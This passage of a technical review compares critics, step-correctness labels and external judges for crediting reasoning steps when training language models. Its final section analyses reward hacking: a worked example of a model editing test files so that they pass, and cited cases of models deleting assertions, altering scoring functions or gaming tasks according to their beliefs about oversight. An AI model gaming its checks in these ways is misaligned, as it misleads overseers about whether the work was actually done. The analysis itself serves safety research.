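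The third method in these experiments differed from BPCO, whose critic beat the group method, in two apparently minor ways: it normalized credit and lacked BPCO's limits on the critic's output. It also used a critic with Monte Carlo targets and a length-adaptive λ, but on the further-trained Qwen model it stopped improving on AIME after about 100 steps.

Qi and colleagues compare the methods at equal numbers of attempts, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the critic's computation and memory. The comparison also doesn't show why BPCO won. Choi and colleagues' variance formula implies that covering more problems reduces noise even when every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so BPCO's lead may come as much from the wider variety of problems as from better credit for individual steps. Giving BPCO's student a single baseline per problem, as POISE does, would separate the two effects.

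### Which laboratories train with a critic

ByteDance published three critic-based methods in 2025: VC-PPO, VAPO and Truncated PPO. In 2026, researchers at Microsoft AI and Mistral AI published CARL and *Le Critique*, both with student models of at most 8 billion parameters. These papers show that laboratories are investing in critics, but they describe experiments rather than the training of a flagship product. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the clearest case of a large released model trained with a critic.

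## Critics compared with labels of step correctness

Without step labels, a trainer has no direct record of whether the reasoning behind an answer was sound. Researchers have measured how much this matters in two ways. Some train language models with step labels or with outcome rewards alone, then compare how often the models get answers and steps wrong. Others test whether a reward model can find the first mistake in a solution. Step labels clearly help a model find mistakes, but there is much less evidence that training with them produces a better problem solver than training with a good critic.

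### Outcome and step feedback on school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the school math problems in GSM8K. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one step that human annotators judged wrong.

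Some versions of the model started from a prompt with five worked examples and were then trained on selected attempts of their own. Others were first trained on human-written solutions. At test time the model made 96 attempts at each problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose the answer. One reward model was trained on human step labels, and a second was trained to predict, after every step, whether the attempt would reach the right answer. The second was therefore a critic with Monte Carlo targets, although Uesato and colleagues used it to choose among finished attempts and never used its changes in value to assign credit to steps.

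| What the model imitated | What chose the answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own attempts with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own attempts with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Its own attempts, picked by the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
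| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then attempts picked by the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then steps picked by the step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When the final answer was chosen by majority vote, training a model to imitate human solutions barely improved the answers but cut the reasoning error from 19.8% to 11.4%. In one solution, an outcome-trained model multiplied correctly to find how many face masks a man uses in two days but explained the step by writing that there are two days in a day, an error that checking only the final answer would miss.

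The size of that gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The two rates were 7.9% and 4.8% when a step counted as wrong only if both annotators said so, and 31.7% and 18.0% when one was enough.

The outcome reward model recovered much of the difference. A model that imitated the attempts the reward model picked had a reasoning error of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for one that imitated attempts with right answers. Neither used step labels or any human solutions beyond the five in its prompt. The reward model probably helped because it was trained on many outcomes and can give a low score to a strange step that usually leads to failure, while the checker accepts every right answer.

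The last two rows of the table are this study's closest comparison of value and correctness as training signals, and their results are practically tied. But the step reward model was trained on only 1,560 labeled solutions, and it started from the outcome reward model's weights, so the two were not independent. One model also chose among whole attempts, while the other chose among candidates for each step.

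Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and the actual outcomes only 77%. They suggest that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. This result is useful for obtaining cheap step labels, but it doesn't show that the model was a good critic. The labeled solutions came from problems where the majority vote was wrong, so the student usually failed on them, and an accurate critic would have given many of the correct early steps a low value. Some of the agreement with step labels may therefore come from overrating the student's chances.

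Mathematics may also be a favorable case for critics trained only on outcomes. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step in mathematics usually makes the final answer wrong, so outcomes agree with step labels more closely than in other fields.

### Human labels on a larger scale

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the study behind the PRM800K labels, reported a result more favorable to step labels. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They then had a fixed language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and used a reward model to pick one solution per problem. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on outcomes and 69.6% for a majority vote.

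Those reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model had a larger set, sampled at random, while the step model had human labels for mostly wrong solutions that looked convincing. For a fairer comparison, the researchers replaced the human labelers with their large step reward model and trained smaller models on the same solutions with either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data.

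Lightman and colleagues were unsure which outcome labels made the right baseline for this experiment. Checking the final answer accepts right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and they thought MATH exaggerates that problem. They also tried outcome labels based on the large reward model's judgment of the whole solution, which worked better than answer checking but not as well as step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* treats the model's judgments as the more relevant baseline but leaves readers to decide. For a critic trained with an answer checker, answer checking is the more relevant comparison, because the critic is trained on the same false positives.

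The results seem to conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues, but the OpenAI team attributes the difference to the number of labels. In its own smaller experiments, a little step supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and step supervision did better only as the number of step labels grew. The explanation is plausible, but the team used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

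### How value and correctness come apart

A student may recover from a wrong step, reach the right answer by luck, or fail after a correct step. The success rates in these three examples are invented.

A critic gives only a small penalty to an error that the model usually corrects, while a person labeling steps would mark the step wrong. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes 398 instead of 408. It checks its multiplication in 85% of attempts. When it checks, it always corrects the slip and succeeds, and otherwise it fails. If its chance of success was 0.90 before the slip, the critic gives the step a credit of 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05.

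A critic can reward an invalid step that happens to give the right answer. For example, a model simplifying 16/64 might strike out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct. If this raises its chance of success from 0.90 to 0.99, the step receives +0.09. Outcome training can still discourage the habit if the model also sees fractions such as 12/24, where striking out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. But it would not remove an invalid method that works on nearly all the training problems.

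A correct step can earn negative credit from a critic if it lowers the chance of success. For example, a student has to find the chance of rolling at least one six in four rolls of a die. It can subtract the chance of no sixes from 1, which it does correctly 90% of the time. Or it can add up the chances of exactly one, two, three and four sixes, which is equally valid, but it does this correctly only 30% of the time. If it chooses each plan half the time, its chance of success at the start is 0.60. Choosing the longer plan lowers that chance to 0.30, so the choice earns −0.30.

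The credits in the first and last cases are right for a trainer who wants more correct answers from this student. The lucky cancellation is a problem even for that trainer, because the method gave the right answer this time but will fail other times.

These differences also explain why labels made from rollouts are noisy. The rule that passes a step if any of eight continuations succeeds can reject valid steps and accept steps that contain mistakes. On a hard problem, where the student completes a valid plan only 5% of the time, the rule would mark a correct step wrong 66% of the time. *SCAN* (2025) likewise attributes misjudged steps mainly to the limits of the model that writes the continuations.

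### The Qwen comparison of three kinds of label

Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, tested how much this noise matters. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter reward model separately on labels from rollouts, a 72-billion-parameter model acting as a judge, and people. The first measure in the table is the F1 score on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model locates the first error in a solution. The second is accuracy when the reward model picks one of eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks.

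| Source of the labels | Labeled examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The comparison between rollouts and the judge is cleaner because both labeled the same solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, which may explain part of their advantage. That advantage is still impressive, since people labeled less than a third as many examples, all on MATH problems, and the resulting model also did best on the harder sets.

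Rollout labels worked well on easy problems. On GSM8K, the model trained on them scored 74.0, ahead of the models trained on judge labels (60.9) and human labels (68.2). On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, it fell to 19.8, compared with 36.1 for judge labels and 44.3 for human labels. Much of this drop came from reporting errors where there were none. On OlympiadBench, another difficult set, it accepted only 41.3% of the solutions that contained no error, while the models trained on judge and human labels accepted 97.1% and 87.3%. One would expect this if the model writing the continuations often failed after a correct step.

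Solutions that reach the right answer through at least one wrong step are a separate weakness. ProcessBench includes 521 of them, nearly all on problems harder than GSM8K. By the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report, a model trained on the public Math-Shepherd rollout labels located the error in about 19 of them. The same base model trained on human labels located it in about 174, but still missed two thirds of the errors.

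The order reversed when the reward models chose among eight solutions, although the differences were small and none of the three beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the same lucky answers, because a reward model loses a point for rejecting a flawed solution whose answer is right. They conclude that choosing among solutions is a poor test of whether a model can judge steps. It is still a reasonable test for someone who only wants right answers, and the cheapest labels did no worse on it.

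How a trainer combines the scores must also depend on what they measure. If each score is the chance that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones were, multiplying them gives the chance that the whole solution is correct. Value estimates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 all predict the same final result, so their product of 0.315 is meaningless, and the trainer should use the last one. In the team's tests, the last score worked best for models trained on rollout labels, while products and minimums suited the other two.

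### Keeping only labels on which two sources agree

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to keep a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed its first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 examples remained. A model trained on these located errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter reduces training time but not the amount of labeling, because every example still needs both labels before they can be compared.

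The team then applied the method to a larger collection and released two reward models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3, both well above the 56.5 of the model trained on human labels. The judge scored 61.2 when the team used it to find the errors directly. So a reward model can outscore one trained on PRM800K without human annotators, but this method replaces them with another model's judgments of each step, which a critic trained only on outcomes does not need.

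The filter also discards the cases where value and correctness differ. If a student makes an error and recovers, the judge marks the error but the rollouts don't reveal it, so the filter removes the example. That makes sense for training a model to find errors, but a critic needs those examples because they show which errors this student can recover from.

### Results on current error-finding tests

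In 2026, models trained only on outcomes still trailed the best step-trained models. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta to predict the final score from every point in a solution. The extra training terms correspond to a critic's Monte Carlo and bootstrapped targets. The model averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, the best result among the outcome-trained models in the comparison. On the benchmark's GSM8K subset it scored 68.9, about the same as the Qwen team's model trained on PRM800K, but on the Omni-MATH subset it scored 28.3, compared with 44.3 for the Qwen model.

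The base models differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone. Scores for the same method also vary a lot between studies. For example, Nikulkov measured 43.2 for an implicit reward model, far above the scores in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*.

Labels from rollouts also still lag behind. A reward model trained on them averaged 27.7 in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026). *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids human step labels in a different way, by using what a language model has already learned about correct reasoning. Its reward model beat a prompted model judge by 8 to 14 points, depending on the part of ProcessBench.

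Reading later steps may make it easier to locate an error in a solution. The reward model in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reads the steps that follow the one it is judging. Without them, it put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases, often because it treated an exploratory detour as a mistake. With them, it did so in 15.7%. A critic that supplies the baseline during training cannot safely read ahead like this. The 14-billion-parameter version of the model scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, below the Qwen team's much larger model from January 2025. On a separate benchmark, it located the earliest error in 54% of failed agent attempts, so finding errors in tool use remains difficult.

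ProcessBench no longer represents the hardest reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more demanding test, built from 200 solutions that leading models of the time wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts marked all 1,860 steps. This took over 500 hours including reviews, or at least 16 minutes per step, which gives some idea of how much expert time reliable labels require at this level. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses both Hard2Verify and DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 records that also covers programming and general reasoning.

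At locating the first error in a solution, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of the 29 models that Pandit and colleagues tested, scored 69.7 on Hard2Verify. Weaker models failed mostly because they accepted nearly every step. Training on correctness labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be good at finding errors in solutions harder than those in its training data.

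More than three quarters of the Hard2Verify solutions answer open-ended problems, such as proofs, that have no short final answer to check. A critic cannot learn from such problems until some other grader supplies an outcome.

### Labels for finding errors and labels for training a student

Correctness labels match the task of finding errors, and the evidence supports using them. The Qwen comparison is the strongest evidence because the judge's labels outperformed rollout labels on the same solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors.

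The case for using value instead of correctness labels to train a student to succeed is mostly theoretical. Jia and colleagues proved that advantages, if estimated accurately, can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Correctness labels have no such guarantee, and a student penalized for each wrong step could stop exploring approaches that it would later have corrected.

The experiments are consistent with this argument but don't settle it. Uesato and colleagues found the two reward models nearly tied, but they used easy problems and a small set of step labels. Pandit and colleagues write that earlier attempts to use step scores as rewards brought only limited improvement over outcome rewards, but many of those scores came from rollout labels rather than from people. CARL and the other recent critics improved on training with outcome rewards alone, which shows that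 credit for steps can help, but none of those experiments compared the critic with a reward model trained on human step labels.

Correctness labels stay valid as the student improves, which is a practical advantage in training. But they cover only the solutions that people read, so a reward model still has to score the student's new attempts. It may become less accurate as the student gets stronger, as Math-Shepherd's reward model seems to have done.

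Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best way to use process reward models in reinforcement learning was still unexplored. To compare critics with step labels directly, researchers could train two copies of one student model on the same problems with the same amount of computation. One copy would receive credit from a critic that had passed tests of ranking and sign, and the other from a reward model trained on PRM800K. Annotators would then need to count the wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers, as Uesato and colleagues did, because final accuracy alone would not reveal the errors that outcome training is most likely to leave.

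## External judges and what the student model knows

The value of a step depends on what the student can do next. An external judge is another model that scores the student's steps without being trained on the student's results, so it has to guess that value. If it relies on its own knowledge, it can mark a search as unnecessary because it already has the fact, or give a high score to a plan that it could finish but the student could not.

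### One question, two students

Kumar and colleagues compare CARL's 3B and 7B students on one question that takes several facts to answer. The 3B student's critic put the chance of success at 0.32, and the 7B student's critic put it at 0.71. A search raised the 3B estimate but not the 7B estimate, because the 7B model had already learned what the search would find.

Suppose the search raised the 3B student's chance of success to 0.60. The correct credit would then be +0.28 when the 3B student runs the search and about zero when the 7B student does. A judge that gives both searches the same score must be wrong about at least one.

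The example also includes a calculation, where the 7B critic's estimate rose when the student used a calculator and fell when it did the arithmetic without one. A judge that multiplies reliably might rate the calculator as unnecessary and approve unaided arithmetic as a method, although this student often gets it wrong.

### What CARL's critic learned about its student

After its warm-up, CARL's critic distinguished questions the student could answer without tools from those it couldn't, with an AUC of 0.93 at 7B and 0.85 at 3B. A question counted as answerable if the student got it right at least once in five attempts without tools.

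These figures are less impressive than they look because the five benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. The 7B student could answer 97% of the GSM8K questions without tools but only 7% of the MuSiQue questions. On an even mixture of the five, a rule that used only a question's benchmark would score an AUC of about 0.87 for the 7B student and 0.89 for the 3B student. The critic's AUC therefore doesn't show that it can detect which individual facts its student has learned.

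The students' behavior after training is better evidence. The table covers the 7B student on the three search benchmarks, where about 370 of the questions were within its knowledge.

| Method | Used a tool, question beyond its knowledge | Used a tool, question within its knowledge | Correct, question within its knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model told to use tools | 100% | 100% | 72.4% |
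| Search-R1 with GRPO | 96.2% | 87.5% | 75.1% |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 95.4% | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| CARL | 97.8% | 38.6% | 87.0% |

CARL's student model searched less than half as often as Search-R1's on questions it could answer without search, and it got more of them right. It still searched on nearly all the questions it couldn't answer alone.

Kumar and colleagues call the searches in the middle column unnecessary, but many were probably useful. A student that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and a search could help it a lot. They checked this with the 3B student by using a stricter definition of "unnecessary".

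| Correct attempts required | CARL, used a tool | Search-R1 with PPO, used a tool | CARL, correct | Search-R1 with PPO, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 of 5 | 49.6% | 85.2% | 79.5% | 68.3% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 38.7% | 84.6% | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 33.5% | 84.1% | 88.9% | 78.2% |

CARL's student used tools less on questions it had answered correctly more often, while Search-R1's tool use hardly changed. This suggests that CARL's student had learned something about its own limits, although it still searched on a third of the questions it had always answered correctly.

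### Why the student searched less

Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop in tool use to the critic's high estimates on familiar questions. A search then earns little credit, and they argue that the student gets a stronger push toward answering directly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the direct answer earns no more credit on average. If the chance of success is 0.73 with or without a search, a direct answer earns +0.27 when it is right and −0.73 when it is wrong, which averages to zero. The search also earns zero, so neither choice should become more common.

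Searching must therefore have lowered the chance of success on some of these questions. In another test that supports this, they forced the trained 7B student to use a tool on 200 questions within its knowledge and varied what the tool returned. Accuracy was 85.5% with the normal search results, 83.0% when the search returned nothing and 79.5% when it returned an irrelevant passage. CARL's basic search engine often returned irrelevant passages, so needless searches would get slightly negative credit on average.

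With a more reliable search engine, the critic might do less to discourage needless searches. A trainer who wants fewer of them would then have to penalize searches in the reward.

### StepTool and GPT-4's ratings

Kumar and colleagues argue that a judge's scores may not reflect what the student model knows, but they did not test CARL against a method that uses such scores. They considered StepTool, the best-known such method, not directly comparable because it relies on richer supervision.

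Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *StepTool*, trained language models to complete requests by calling online services. GPT-4 read the request, every step and the final answer. It then rated each step's contribution to the answer from 0 to 5 and judged whether the attempt had solved the task. Each intermediate step earned

reward = α × (1 if the call succeeded, otherwise 0) + contribution,

where α sets the weight of a successful call. Simple rules checked the format of each call, and GPT-4 checked whether a correctly formatted call had actually worked. The last step earned a reward for solving the task. StepTool also trains a critic, but this critic predicts the sum of these rewards instead of the chance of success.

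The ratings helped. A 7-billion-parameter student trained with StepTool completed 61.1% of the tasks in the largest test group, compared with 50.9% when trained using PPO with only the final reward. StepTool led by 6 to 10 points on the other three groups. Performance also dropped when Yu and colleagues set all the intermediate rewards to zero, so at least part of the gain came from those rewards.

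GPT-4 also judged which test tasks counted as completed, so the student may have learned partly to produce attempts that GPT-4 rates highly. The share of the relevant tools that the student used depends less on GPT-4's ratings, and it rose from 80% to 87% in the same group. A real improvement is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain.

StepTool's success is only weak evidence about the effects of a mismatch between what the judge and the student know. Its tasks include fetching the comments on a particular video, which neither GPT-4 nor the student could know in advance. A judge is much more likely to make a mistake on a question such as when a film's director was born, because it may know the answer when the student doesn't.

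The form of the reward causes two other problems. The first is that a needless call that runs without an error still earns α, so a student can collect more reward by making more calls. The shaping guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not cover such bonuses, because they don't cancel over an attempt. The second problem is that GPT-4 rates each step after seeing the final answer. If a search found the right fact and the student then ignored it, GPT-4 could reasonably rate the search as contributing nothing, even though the search had raised the chance of success.

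A fair comparison would keep CARL's students, tools and segments and replace only the changes in the critic's value estimates with a judge's ratings. Reporting the results separately for questions within and beyond the student's knowledge would show whether the mismatch matters.

### GPT-5 as a value estimator

The most direct evidence on whether a judge can predict a student's success comes from Shan and colleagues. They gave GPT-5 partial solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-8B-Base, and asked it to estimate the student's chance of finishing correctly. They compared these predictions with the results of real continuations. In one version, the prompt also gave the student's size and average success rate. The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions.

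| Model making the prediction | Told about the student | Not told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B critic, trained on outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The square root of the error was about 0.36 for GPT-5, even with the extra facts, and about 0.23 for the trained critic. The student's average success rate in the sample prompt is 0.29. If the test states had the same average, always predicting 0.29 would give a squared error of at most 0.21 (a square root of 0.45), and probably much less, so GPT-5 may have done little better than a constant prediction.

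Shan and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5's lack of information about this particular student. Including the student's size and average in the prompt closed about a third of it. The rest could come from patterns in the student's behavior that those two facts do not convey, or from a simpler fault in how GPT-5 uses the scale. If GPT-5 ranked the states well but scored them consistently too high, a trainer could fix most of the error by fitting its scores to a few hundred real outcomes. Shan and colleagues did not test this.

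GPT-5 located first errors better than any of the other 28 models in Pandit and colleagues' test on difficult mathematics, so the result does not show that it is bad at finding mistakes. A judge can correctly find no error in a partial solution and still be unable to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter model will finish it. The much stronger models released since GPT-5 may estimate value better, but they still need some evidence about which problems this student can solve.

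The untrained critic in the middle row was the same model as the student, yet its error was more than twice GPT-5's. Some of that error may come from a base model's difficulty in following instructions, but a model evidently cannot predict its own success just because it is the one doing the task. The student's hidden states do seem to contain the needed information, since Choi and colleagues' simple regression on them predicted success about as well as a full-size critic. That regression, like the trained critic here, had learned from real outcomes.

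### Giving a general model the student's record

A trainer can give a value model much more information about the student model than its size and average score. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a value model that takes a list of questions the student has attempted, each marked pass or fail, and predicts whether the student will solve a new one. When the student improves, the trainer updates the list instead of retraining the value model.

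V0 first converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second component, pretrained to make predictions from small tables, then compares the new question with those in the student's record. The V0 team, which is separate from the Qwen researchers, found that such a model can reduce its error just by distinguishing strong students from weak ones, without using the question at all. To counter this, they also trained V0 on pairs of questions from the same student's record, one solved and one failed, so that only differences between the questions could help.

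The table shows AUC for ranking questions by how likely a given student is to solve them. The ordinary critic learned from the student's results during training.

| Student | Ordinary critic, first pass through the data | V0, first pass | Ordinary critic, whole run | V0, whole run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.708 | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.731 | 0.893 | 0.898 | 0.904 |
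| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.637 | 0.883 | 0.830 | 0.879 |

V0's lead was largest at the beginning, when the ordinary critic had seen few results. With the 4B student, the lead almost disappeared over the whole run. A record of past results is therefore a good substitute for the critic's early training, at least for judging whole questions.

V0 makes its prediction before the student writes anything, so it cannot assign credit to steps. Zhang and colleagues use it to decide how many attempts each problem should get and which of several models should handle a request. *V0.5* (2026) uses V0's predictions alongside a few attempts as a baseline for training, and the updates were smaller and steadier than with GRPO. Extending V0 to single steps would require a record of how the student fared from partial solutions, the same data that trains an ordinary critic.

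### Why a different model can sometimes help

The argument so far favors measuring value with the student itself. Setlur and colleagues argue for using a different model, which they call the prover. The reward for a step is

Q(student) + α × A(prover).

The first term is the student's chance of success after the step. The second is the change in the prover's chance of success across the step, weighted by α.

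They point out that using the student's own advantage in the second term would only make the existing update larger, because policy-gradient training already favors actions in proportion to their advantage. This doesn't conflict with CARL's results, because the argument is about the average update with exact values, while CARL's critic helps by reducing the noise in updates from a limited number of attempts.

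A prover adds information when it distinguishes between the student's possible steps more clearly than the student does. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the student's improvement that rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across those steps. The bound falls if the prover tends to rank the steps in the reverse of the order given by the student's own advantages.

One simple prover is the student given K attempts, which succeeds if at least one attempt does. If the student's chance of success from some point is q, this prover's chance is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. The table applies the formula to two pairs of steps.

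| Student's chances after the two steps | Gap for the student | Gap with K = 4 | Gap with K = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Allowing four attempts makes the difference clearer when the student is weak but nearly erases it when the student is already likely to succeed. Consistent with this, Setlur and colleagues found that four attempts (K = 4) worked better than 2 or 32 for guiding a 2-billion-parameter model's search for solutions.

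A prover that is too capable can harm the student's training. In one experiment, a student rewarded according to a strong prover's chance of success learned to produce only rephrasings of the question. Every rephrasing earned a high reward because the prover could solve the problem from any of them. An external judge that scores a step by whether the judge could finish the solution from there would have the same fault.

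The best prover was sometimes weaker than the student. In reinforcement learning with students of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both. The students' final accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and they needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The prover was not updated during training and the students soon surpassed it, but its scores continued to help.

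The student's knowledge still matters in these results, because the reward includes the student's chance of success and the bound requires that roughly the same steps be good for both the prover and the student. In CARL's example, using the 7B model as a prover for the 3B student would give the search no progress credit, but the first term of the reward would still favor the search because it raises the student's chance of success.

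This method uses outcome labels throughout, although Kumar and colleagues write that it needs step-level annotation, and in an appendix that it needs either annotation or a prover able to verify intermediate reasoning. The prover only has to finish solutions. Setlur and colleagues sampled solutions from the prover, had it complete each one from many intermediate points, and automatically compared the final answers with the reference answers. They then trained a model to predict the resulting success rates. The outcomes are the prover's, however, and collecting them takes extra rollouts.

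### StepWiser, a judge trained on the student's outcomes

A judge can also learn about the student the way a critic does. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, trained a judge that writes out its reasoning about a step before calling it good or bad. To label each step for training, they had the student continue 16 times from the end of the step. One labeling rule compares the success rates before and after the step. For the 7B student, it labels the step bad if the rate falls to 70% of its earlier level or lower. If the rate was 0.60 before the step, for example, the step is labeled bad at 0.40 but not at 0.45. Another rule uses Setlur and colleagues' reward, with four attempts by the student as the prover.

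The judge is told to check whether a step contains a mistake, but it is trained to predict whether the step lowered this student model's chance of success. It still became much better at finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, the 7B judge scored 61.9, compared with 39.7 for a judge trained on the same labels to give a verdict without reasoning. The Qwen team's model trained on human labels scored 56.5, although it started from a different base model. Labels from rollouts can therefore be more useful for finding errors than the Qwen comparison suggested.

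Both the written reasoning and the training method improved the judge's score. With the first labeling rule, the full judge scored 60.5. A judge trained by reinforcement learning to answer without reasoning scored 47.9, and one trained to imitate the labels scored 35.7. Labels that measured a change in success also worked better than labels that passed a step if at least one continuation from it succeeded, which gave a score of 53.8.

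Xiong and colleagues also used the judge to choose training data. The student wrote several solutions to each problem, and the judge picked the one with the best steps among those with correct answers. Fine-tuning on these solutions raised the 7B student's average on two sets of mathematics problems from 60.1% to 63.0%, compared with 60.9% after fine-tuning on solutions chosen only by their final answers. The gain is modest and comes from one answer per problem. It shows that step scores can identify better solutions to imitate, but not that they would work as credit in reinforcement learning.

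Labeling the steps for the 7B student took about 14 days on eight Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly 2,700 GPU-hours, and training the judge took another five days. CARL's entire warm-up for a student of the same size took about 420 hours on faster chips. StepWiser's labels, like Math-Shepherd's, go out of date as the student improves.

### Where external judges have the advantage

An external judge's main strength is that it can score an attempt without any earlier results from the student. This matters most when the student always fails, because a critic or a group average then provides no training signal. A judge can still distinguish a failed attempt that set up the problem correctly from one that did not.

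A judge can also explain what went wrong in terms a person can check. Critics that write out their reasoning, such as GenAC's, produce similar explanations, but their training rewards the accuracy of their predictions, not of their explanations. When a task has no answer to check, such as a request for advice, a judge can also supply the outcome reward, as GPT-4 did in StepTool.

To provide these advantages, a judge has to read every attempt. CARL's training run generated about 640,000 attempts, and the 7B student wrote roughly 1,300 tokens per attempt in testing. At that length, a judge would have to read more than 800 million tokens, in addition to writing its own output.

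Zhang's survey of credit assignment classes both critics and judges as stand-ins until someone calibrates them against real continuations or controlled changes to a step. A trainer should therefore test a judge in the same way as a critic.

The trainer could also give the critic the judge's comments on the attempt so far. The critic would learn from this student's outcomes how much each kind of comment matters. A warning about a slip that the student usually corrects would barely change the critic's estimate, while a warning about a missing fact might lower it sharply. The comments would not bias training at λ = 1 as long as the judge produced them without access to the action about to receive credit.

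## What the critic learns when the outcome reward is flawed

A critic predicts the score that the checker will give, whether or not the work deserves it. If the model being trained can pass the check without doing the task, an accurate critic gives credit to the steps that make this possible.

### An accurate critic and an editable test

Suppose a student model has to repair a program and gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass. It can also change the test files. It passes 95% of the time when it edits the tests to fit its faulty code, and 40% of the time when it leaves them alone. While edits are rare, the value before the choice is about 0.40, so an edit gets an advantage of 0.95 − 0.40 = +0.55.

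As the student edits the tests more often, honest repairs lose credit. If it edits them in half its attempts, the value before the choice is 0.675, so an edit earns +0.275 and an honest repair earns −0.275 on average.

Preparatory steps also earn credit. Suppose that after opening the test files, the student edits them 60% of the time. Its chance of passing is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73. If edits are otherwise rare, opening the files earns +0.33 and the edit earns +0.22.

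A more accurate critic makes this worse. At λ = 0, a critic that rated the edited state at only 0.60 would give the edit +0.20, and further training on outcomes would move that credit toward +0.55. Calibration and ranking tests would not reveal the problem, because they compare the critic's estimates with results from the same checker.

The flaw is in the reward, so training without a critic would also reinforce the edit. In GRPO, attempts that include the edit would usually score above the group average. A good critic speeds up this reinforcement because it assigns credit with less noise, and to the edit instead of the whole attempt.

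*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites coding models that overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions, altered scoring functions or ended programs early to pass without a correct solution. On science questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that a reward for the final answer teaches models to guess and verify, because a lucky search gets the same reward as a derivation. The paper leaves a controlled training experiment to later work.

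The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). But *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. An accurate critic could teach a student to cheat selectively in the same way, since the critic's value estimate rises after an edit the checker would miss and falls after one it would catch.

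### Step labels as a form of oversight

Step annotators can judge the method as well as the result. PRM800K's annotators marked a step negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, so an annotator with similar instructions could reject the test edit even though the tests pass.

*Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces this idea to the research organization Ought and the researcher Paul Christiano. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), which Stuhlmüller and Byun published as *Supervise process, not outcomes*, notes that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, without having watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought argues that AI developers should trust systems for similar reasons. Supervising the process would help with tasks whose results take decades to appear, and would leave no outcome measure for a system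 to game. Ought calls this "safety by construction", but concedes that training on outcomes can almost always do better on any single metric.

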